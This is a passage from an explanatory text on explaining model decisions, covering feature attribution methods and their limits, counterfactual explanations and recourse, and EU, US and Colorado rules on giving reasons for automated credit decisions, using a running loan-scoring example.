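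Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in unknown inputs with values typical of people who share the known ones. Learning that the applicant has no car then lowers the expected score to 0.1, just as learning about the income would. Income and car ownership each get −0.05, so the definition attributes half the reduction to a fact the formula never uses. Programs often simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Income then gets the full −0.1 and car ownership gets zero, which describes the formula better. But the program has to score people with low incomes and cars, who don't appear in the pool. If the model was learned from data, its training may have done nothing to shape its outputs for such people.

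Each of these numbers is a correct answer to a different contrastive question. But readers are seldom told which comparison the program used or how wide a neighbourhood it sampled, and they cannot work out either from "income: −0.4" alone.

### Gradients and saliency maps

Engineers with access to the inside of a neural network can calculate slopes, which show how the output changes with each input, instead of using altered copies of the input. The calculation is almost the same as the one used to adjust the weights during training. For a photograph, it gives a slope for every pixel, and a saliency map displays the size of these slopes as brightness.

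At the refused applicant's values, the slope of the loan formula is 0.2 for income, 0.2 for missed payments and 0.1 for address. For the approved applicant, the slope for income is 0.6. A slope can be calculated without a comparison, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. If the income curve is flat above $40,000, the slope at $50,000 is zero, even though an applicant with that income would have scored much lower with none.

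Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argued that an attribution method should give an input a non-zero score if changing that input alone, from a baseline to its actual value, changes the output. They also required two networks that always give the same outputs to receive the same attributions. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the slopes on the way:

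IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Between the approved applicant and the refused one, A and B fall together from 1 to 0. The slope for income falls from 0.6 to 0.2, averaging 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change in A (−1) gives a score of −0.4. This score matches SHAP's for the loan formula, but the two methods can differ on other functions. In a real network, a program adds up the slopes at separate points along the line. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the total within 5% of the exact value.

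Researchers later found counterexamples to the original claim that only integrated gradients met its stated requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of requirements that single it out within a class of methods. As with SHAP, such requirements do not determine the baseline. For images, the baseline is commonly a black picture. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a perfectly black pixel then always gets zero, even if the network recognises crows by their black feathers.

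### Maps that survive the loss of the model

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They tested a large image classifier and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothing.

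Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to locate important regions. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and a random one cannot help anyone debug the trained network.

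Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any learning.

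The result for integrated gradients was mixed. When the scores kept their positive and negative signs, randomising the top layers almost immediately removed any correlation between the old and new scores. But a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's value, which copies the outline of the picture onto the map, so an analyst who judged the map by eye could easily have accepted it.

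*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend partly on the pictures. In a picture with a single object, any method that traces outlines will highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. The paper's experiments instead combined two objects in one image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. The original case against the method may therefore have been too broad.

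Passing the test proves little. A program that coloured pixels at random, with the network's weights as the seed, would pass because its picture would change when the weights changed.

### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

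The researchers then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

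Agreement on the top five facts about defendants was somewhat better, but this means little because there were only seven facts to choose from. Any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average.

Agreement between methods varied most for images. LIME and SHAP, which scored the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

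Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the COMPAS tests, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with integrated gradients. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both measure slopes close to the case, while integrated gradients measure the difference from a baseline. With the loan formula, plain gradients give income 0.2 and integrated gradients give it a magnitude of 0.4. Both values are correct, but they are misleading if someone reads both simply as "importance".

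Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In about a third of the answers, people cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and in another third they chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because it would lead people to reject an explanation that correctly revealed strange behaviour. The researchers also asked the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five did not know, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% lacked a principled approach, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

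Developers can also make such explanations mislead on purpose, as earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for many models, an applicant who sees that income had a positive share and infers that earning more would raise the score can be doing no better than guessing.

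A bank might score applicants on income alone, using one of two models. In model 1, the score rises steadily from 0.2 at an income of zero to 0.5 at $50,000, and keeps rising. In model 2, it rises from 0.2 at zero to 0.6 at $40,000, then falls to 0.5 at $50,000 and keeps falling. Against a baseline of zero, both SHAP and integrated gradients give an income of $50,000 a share of 0.3 in either model. An applicant with that income can't tell from the share which model the bank uses, and so can't tell whether earning an extra $1,000 would raise the score, as in model 1, or lower it, as in model 2.

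The theorems apply to any method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. If the model is a sum of one function per input, a linear method gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The main theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

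It concerns what happens when one input changes within a limited range around the case. Two common uses depend on this: finding out whether raising or lowering an input would improve a result, and finding out whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In each use, a person has to tell two kinds of model apart, such as those in which more income helps and those in which it does not. Let "specificity" be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model of one kind, and "sensitivity" the lowest for any model of the other kind. If the person sees only the attribution, then

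specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and so reaches this limit without any information about the model.

The proof requires that some of the baseline lie outside the range in question and that the class of possible models include functions made of straight pieces, as in the income example. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but the loan formula does not, because its inputs have only two values and its form is known. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not establish whether trained networks are usually easier to interpret.

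Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test cases. They found the true answer by running the network on 20 copies of each case, with one input moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

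Twenty runs of the network per input were enough to establish the true answer, which comes to 400 runs for a model with 20 inputs. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 samples to compute SHAP values for a credit dataset with that many inputs. The best way to find out what would happen if an input changed is usually to change it and look, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, although they also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

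They cite a published study in which researchers analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. But a value near zero can also result from effects that cancel out between the baseline and the case.

### Building models that are easier to score

Some later work has changed the models instead of the attribution methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) added agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. Practitioners would then see fewer contradictions, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Agreement is more reassuring if training produced it by making the model more linear, since most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

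*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead scores groups of inputs. It includes a proof that scoring each input separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, whereas group scores can succeed. In the loan example, a single score of −0.8 for income and missed payments would avoid arbitrarily splitting the score in half. The applicant would learn that the two inputs form a group, but not what either would do alone.

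*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network designed to let people see how much each image patch contributes. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it did better on that test than guided backpropagation, but the test cannot show that the original maps were correct.

A change to the model can also make its explanations worse without anyone noticing. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to train a language model to predict which human-rights articles applicants claimed a state had violated. They added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations. Accuracy and measured fairness stayed about the same, but in all five training runs the words that SHAP ranked highest became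 less able to reproduce the model's prediction on their own. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

Their measure has a weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in such tests, because words can matter in combination. Still, a developer who has checked SHAP's faithfulness on one version of a model should not assume it will hold for the next, even if the new version is equally accurate.

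### The case for attributions

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that people cannot properly contest a decision with LIME or SHAP, because they would be challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. He adds that small changes in a case can greatly alter its explanation without changing the prediction. This is a fair objection to a LIME line that fits badly or a SHAP value estimated from too few samples. But an exact SHAP value with a stated comparison is an average of differences between the model's real outputs. Here, −0.4 is the average change in score when income changes, as the approved applicant's details are changed into the refused applicant's in a random order. The refused applicant could recompute this value from four scores, and could also object that the bank had chosen an unsuitable comparison.

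Engineers looking for faults can use less precise attributions, because they can test whatever an attribution suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish "Christianity" from "Atheism" in newsgroup posts. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained after people had removed many such words was less accurate on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw LIME explanations were good at picking the better classifier, even though the worse one was more accurate on the newsgroup posts.

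In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw the image patches LIME highlighted, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

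This is encouraging but limited evidence. The same students answered the same questions twice, and being asked again may have made some of them more suspicious. Snow is also easy to recognise once someone highlights it. An engineer would find a faint pattern of pixels, like those in Ilyas's experiment, much harder to interpret.

### From the model to the world

When a network predicts a disease accurately and an attribution shows which parts of a scan it used, scientists may hope to learn something about the disease itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that conclusions about the disease do not follow, however accurate the network and however faithful the attribution. Accuracy means that the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the network.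 Neither establishes that the network reaches its answers the way nature produces the outcomes.

In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave's team tested the markers' influence by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the label. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

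The attribution was faithful and helped expose the fault. But the map showed the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung. To tell a sign of disease from a sign of where the image came from, the researchers needed to know how the images were collected and what radiologists look for.

Testing at more hospitals will not always reveal such a fault. Oh and Jin consider a network that responds to how patients are positioned for the X-ray. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital available for testing, this network will make the same predictions as one that responds to the disease. To tell the two networks apart, someone would have to find or create an exception, such as a ward where staff position every patient identically. Knowing where to look requires knowledge about hospitals, which the network's outputs do not contain.

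Even a network that is right about every possible case could work differently from the process it predicts. The two loan trees that check income and missed payments in opposite orders make the same decision about every applicant, so nobody can tell from those decisions which order the bank used. Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful attribution can suggest a hypothesis about the world if other evidence makes it credible, such as established theory or results from similar systems. If a network relies on a particular gene to predict a disease, a biologist has a reason to investigate that gene, but would have to alter it in the laboratory to learn whether it causes the disease.

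## What would have changed the decision, and what the law requires people to be told

A bank can change an entry in a refused applicant's file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. A counterfactual explanation reports the result of such a trial by stating how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

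They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They thought none of this required describing the model's inner workings, so a bank could explain its refusals without revealing its formula.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the error is small. A search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the model gives the desired output. It looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

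λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the real and the altered data. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and λ determines how heavy it is. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′.

In the loan formula, an output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, and distance is the number of inputs changed. The refused applicant has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1.

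| What changes | Score | Decision | Penalty plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | Refused | λ |
| Income only | 0.3 | Refused | λ + 1 |
| Missed payments only | 0.3 | Refused | λ + 1 |
| Income and missed payments | 0.9 | Approved | 2 |
| All three inputs | 0.8 | Approved | 3 |

If λ is 1, the option that minimizes the objective is to change nothing, which is useless to the applicant. Once λ is above 2, it is to change income and missed payments together. The bank can then tell the applicant, "If you had had sufficient income and no missed payments, we would have approved the loan."

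With the approved applicant as the comparison, SHAP assigns −0.4 each to income and missed payments. Fixing only one of these problems would raise the score by 0.2, to 0.3, and the bank would refuse the loan again. But an applicant who sees two equal numbers might reasonably conclude that fixing one would get them halfway and could be enough. The counterfactual prevents this mistake, as long as the applicant knows that it describes the smallest change that works. An auditor can also check it easily by entering the altered data and running the formula once.

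The applicant can't tell from the counterfactual how far the score fell below the threshold, or that the formula uses the address.

### How the distance affects the advice

For a neural network, the search usually follows slopes, changing the inputs in small steps. If a program searched the loan formula this way and let income and missed payments take any value, the smallest total change that brings the score to 0.5 would set both to about 0.618. But A can only be 0 or 1, so no real applicant could have these values.

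Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would make the network predict an average result. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

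The answer still depended on the distance measure used. The table shows the results of three measures for one Black student whose predicted grade was below average.

| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student's real data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
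| Absolute differences, scaled by each input's spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unscaled measure counts one point of grade average the same as one point on the exam, although grade averages vary by a point or two and exam scores by dozens. It therefore counts a large change in grades as a small one. For another student, it produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4.

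Squaring the differences also affects the result. Changing two inputs by one unit each gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while changing one input by two units gives 4, so a squared measure favours small changes to many inputs. With absolute differences, both totals are 2. Measures that use absolute differences tend to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter. In the last row of the table, the student's grade average does not change.

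Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each absolute difference by the input's median absolute deviation. Suppose five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000. The median is $40,000, and the incomes differ from it by $20,000, $10,000, $0, $10,000 and $60,000. The median of these differences is $10,000, so a $10,000 change in income counts as one unit, and it still would if the richest applicant earned $1 million.

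This scale reflects how much applicants differ from each other, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one of them to change. If the number of missed payments has a median absolute deviation of 1, the search treats one fewer missed payment as equal to $10,000 more income. The scale fails completely in a pool where 80% of applicants have no missed payments, because the median absolute deviation of that number is 0 and the program would have to divide by it. Wachter and colleagues offered their measure as a first choice that developers should adapt to each task.

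A counterfactual for a photograph can be too close to the original to explain anything. The nearest image that a classifier labels differently is usually an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original to a person. Wachter and colleagues accepted that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for such data until researchers could describe what makes an altered image realistic.

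### Several true answers

In the refused applicant's case, only one set of changes would have reversed the decision without including anything unnecessary. But the applicant who scored 0.49 on the bank's 200-item scorecard could have reached 0.5 by changing any of thousands of pairs of items, and an explanation that named any one of those pairs would be true.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals that differ from each other. A program can find them by starting the search from different random points. Seeing several makes an applicant more likely to find a change they can make, but the bank still decides which ones to show. Even if it showed only true counterfactuals, a bank that wanted more savings customers could favour those that involve opening a savings account.

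It could also avoid giving answers that would embarrass it. In the law-student test, the counterfactuals for the Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change race, even though the same network made the predictions. So although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the result, the absence of race is not evidence that it was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistical analysis was probably better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

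### Advice that people cannot use

A search may return a change that nobody can make, such as being younger or belonging to another race. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs they control. Their method applies to linear models. Developers specify which inputs a person can change and in which direction, and the program then either finds a set of changes within those limits that would alter the decision or proves that none exists.

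Such a proof lets an auditor count how many applicants a lender has left with no way to qualify. The result depends heavily on which inputs the developers label as changeable. Nobody can undo a missed payment from last year, and in the United States it can stay on a credit report for up to seven years, so B in the loan formula is harder to change than it looks. The refused applicant can look for a better-paid job, but to improve B they can only pay on time and wait.

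Changing one input in real life may also change others. Suppose a bank adds an applicant's annual income to twice their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves totals of at least 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 has a total of 80. A program that treats the inputs as independent will calculate that income must rise by 20. But if the applicant saves half of any extra income over the next year, a rise of 10 also adds 5 to their savings, which brings the total to 50 + 2 × 25 = 100. The applicant therefore needs only half the increase that the program calculated.

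The error can also go the other way. If the refused applicant clears their record but moves to another city for the better-paid job, C becomes 0 and the score is 0.8 instead of the expected 0.9. They would still get the loan here, but not from a bank with a threshold of 0.85. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that programs should recommend actions and use a causal model to work out all the effects of each action. This would solve the problem if the bank had a correct causal model of its customers' lives, but it almost never does.

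Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated the inputs as independent. They pointed out that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data. Correcting a mistyped income does not change the applicant's savings, so independence is a sensible assumption for that purpose. It is a poor assumption for advice about the future, and applicants may well read a counterfactual as advice.

### Advice that expires

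A counterfactual describes one version of a model, but people usually need months to act on it, and the bank may have retrained the model by then. The search for a counterfactual makes this worse because it stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between refusal and approval, so someone who only just qualifies under the current model may be refused by the retrained one. When Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give people a diabetes risk score of 0.5, the examples they printed all had scores of 0.51.

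*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju, shows that existing methods' advice on how to change a decision often stopped working once the model was retrained on data that had shifted, such as data from a later period. Their method searches for changes that would still succeed if the model's parameters moved by a limited amount in the least helpful direction. Such advice lasts longer but generally requires more of the applicant.

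A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a year. It would then carry the risk itself, and would sometimes have to lend to people its newest model would reject.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, argues that both counterfactuals and short lists of reasons depend on assumptions that people easily overlook. These include that a change in an input corresponds to an action the person can take, that the action affects nothing in their life except this decision, and that the model stays the same. These assumptions matter less to someone disputing a past refusal, because the model and the file that produced it are already fixed.

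### The dispute over a European right to explanation

European law has so far done more to help people contest a decision than to help them plan for the next one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

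The binding articles do not mention a right to an explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties.

Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the regulation created a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman thought it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, and that organisations owed people only a general description of how their systems worked. On this view, a bank could meet its duty with a privacy notice written before anyone applied. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if it enables people to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

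Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly as a way around this dispute. Organisations could offer them voluntarily, for approvals as well as refusals, and give people more than the law required.

### A mobile phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the main question. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, and D&B challenged the order in court, citing a trade secret.

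D&B had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It had also reported a score to her that indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The Austrian court that heard D&B's challenge ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK brought a case against them.

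The Viennese court that heard CK's case asked an expert what D&B ought to disclose. The expert included the personal data D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

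The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision or state their view of it, which they cannot properly do until they understand the reasons for it.

The Court also held that an organisation cannot meet the duty by simply handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

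In the Court's view, Wachter was wrong about the right to an explanation, but the information it was willing to accept is close to the counterfactuals she and her colleagues proposed. The Court left the Viennese judges to decide whether such information would be enough in this case.

A single counterfactual may not be enough to comply. "With sufficient income and no missed payments, we would have approved the loan" omits the address, although the loan formula uses it. The bank could comply more safely by listing the income, missed payments and address in the applicant's file and adding that either improvement alone would still have led to refusal, while both together would have led to approval, whatever the address. That explanation takes three sentences and covers every possible decision. A bank whose model has hundreds of interacting inputs cannot give an explanation that is both brief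 and complete, and the judgment does not specify how much the bank may leave out.

SHAP values are a worse match for what the Court suggested. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that people can't generally infer from a share of −0.4 for income what a different income would have led to. The words "actually applied" also exclude explanations that are merely plausible. D&B would have to explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, including why that profile differed from the favourable score it gave CK.

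The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever access would compromise a business secret. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This may give some people access to the formula, which a counterfactual alone would not, but it depends on an official who may need expert help to understand the formula.

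Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, but it can apply to a scoring agency even when the agency's client makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees to a contract, carries one out or ends one. A lender that gives the score only slight weight may still fall outside the rule.

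These rights could change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that the amendments were still under negotiation when separate changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The binding text of the EU's AI Act includes a right to explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of how the system contributed to the decision and what the decision's main elements were.

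Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to solely automated decisions, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the D&B ruling, its main use in lending is therefore likely to be where a person made the final decision with a system's help.

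It is not entirely clear when the right starts to apply. In 2026, a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act's timetable. The amended timetable, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, applies the Act from 2 August 2026 with listed exceptions, which do not include Article 86. However, the Omnibus postponed the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

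A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet cover any. An applicant could reply that lawmakers did not change the date the article takes effect, and that the article refers directly to systems listed in Annex III. The wording does not clearly favour either side, so an applicant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 should probably rely on the GDPR where it applies.

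Technical methods can supply only part of what Article 86 requires. If the system's score determined a decision, a counterfactual or an attribution can help identify the decision's main elements. To learn what role the system played, someone has to find out whether the loan officer looked at the score, how much weight bank policy gave it and whether officers ever overrule it. Analyzing the model can't recover that information, which is in the bank's records and its employees' memories.

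### The reasons American lenders must give

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

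According to the official interpretation of the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The sample form in Regulation B includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and a similar entry for overdue debts. A lender that used the loan formula could meet its duty to the refused applicant by ticking both. Both reasons would be true, but the applicant could still conclude, as with the SHAP values, that fixing one problem might be enough.

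The regulation calls these statements reasons, but they count as causes here because the lender does not have to justify them. Under an unintuitive rule, such as one that penalises applications made at night, the lender could cite the time of the application in the notice without explaining why it should matter.

Lenders can choose how to identify the principal reasons. The official interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows others:

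- The lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people whose total was at or just above the passing score.
- The lender does the same with the average for all applicants.

These methods suit a scorecard, where every factor has its own points. With the loan formula, the lender would need a convention such as SHAP's to divide the interaction term, and the order of the reasons would then depend on the comparison, as it did for the SHAP values. A notice that lists up to four reasons would include both income and missed payments whichever comparison the lender used. But if a model uses 130 inputs, changing the comparison can change which four reasons the notice lists.

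Attribution methods can therefore produce the kind of list Regulation B requires, if they describe the model accurately. The disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found are a practical problem for lenders because two methods may list different reasons for the same refusal, and those reasons can't always all be principal reasons. With a readable additive model, a lender can avoid most of this problem by taking the points directly from the scorecard.

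In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by claiming that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. Nor can the lender tick the nearest entry on the sample form if that entry does not reflect the real reason. Regulation B itself requires lenders to give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The circulars do not create duties, and the agency can withdraw them without changing the regulation.

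### Colorado's replacement law

The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was broader. An organisation that used a high-risk system to make an adverse decision about someone's job, home or loan would have had to describe the reasons for the decision, how much the system contributed to it, and the type and source of the data. The requirement resembled Article 86 and also covered decisions in which people took part.

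The Colorado AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law as limited to automated technologies that organisations use for "consequential decisions". It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on what organisations must tell people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it applies when an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision. A bank that used a score as one important factor among several might therefore have to comply, even if an employee made the final choice.

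Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law requires disclosures about adverse outcomes, which include worse prices and terms and decisions that materially reduce someone's access to a service. An applicant who received a loan at an unusually high interest rate could therefore be entitled to a disclosure. The bank could use an attribution or a counterfactual to describe what raised the rate, but it would again have to consult its own procedures to establish how much the tool influenced the decision.

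The Colorado law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general has finished the required rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine says a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Until it takes effect, someone in Colorado who is denied a loan has to rely mainly on the reasons that federal law requires lenders to give.

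## Explanations that a language model gives of its own answers

A bank could also have a language model read each application, make the decision and write the legally required reasons. The applicant could then ask follow-up questions and get fluent replies, which isn't possible with a list of SHAP values. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such replies self-explanations and consider them highly plausible, but question whether they faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision.

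### How a model produces a reason

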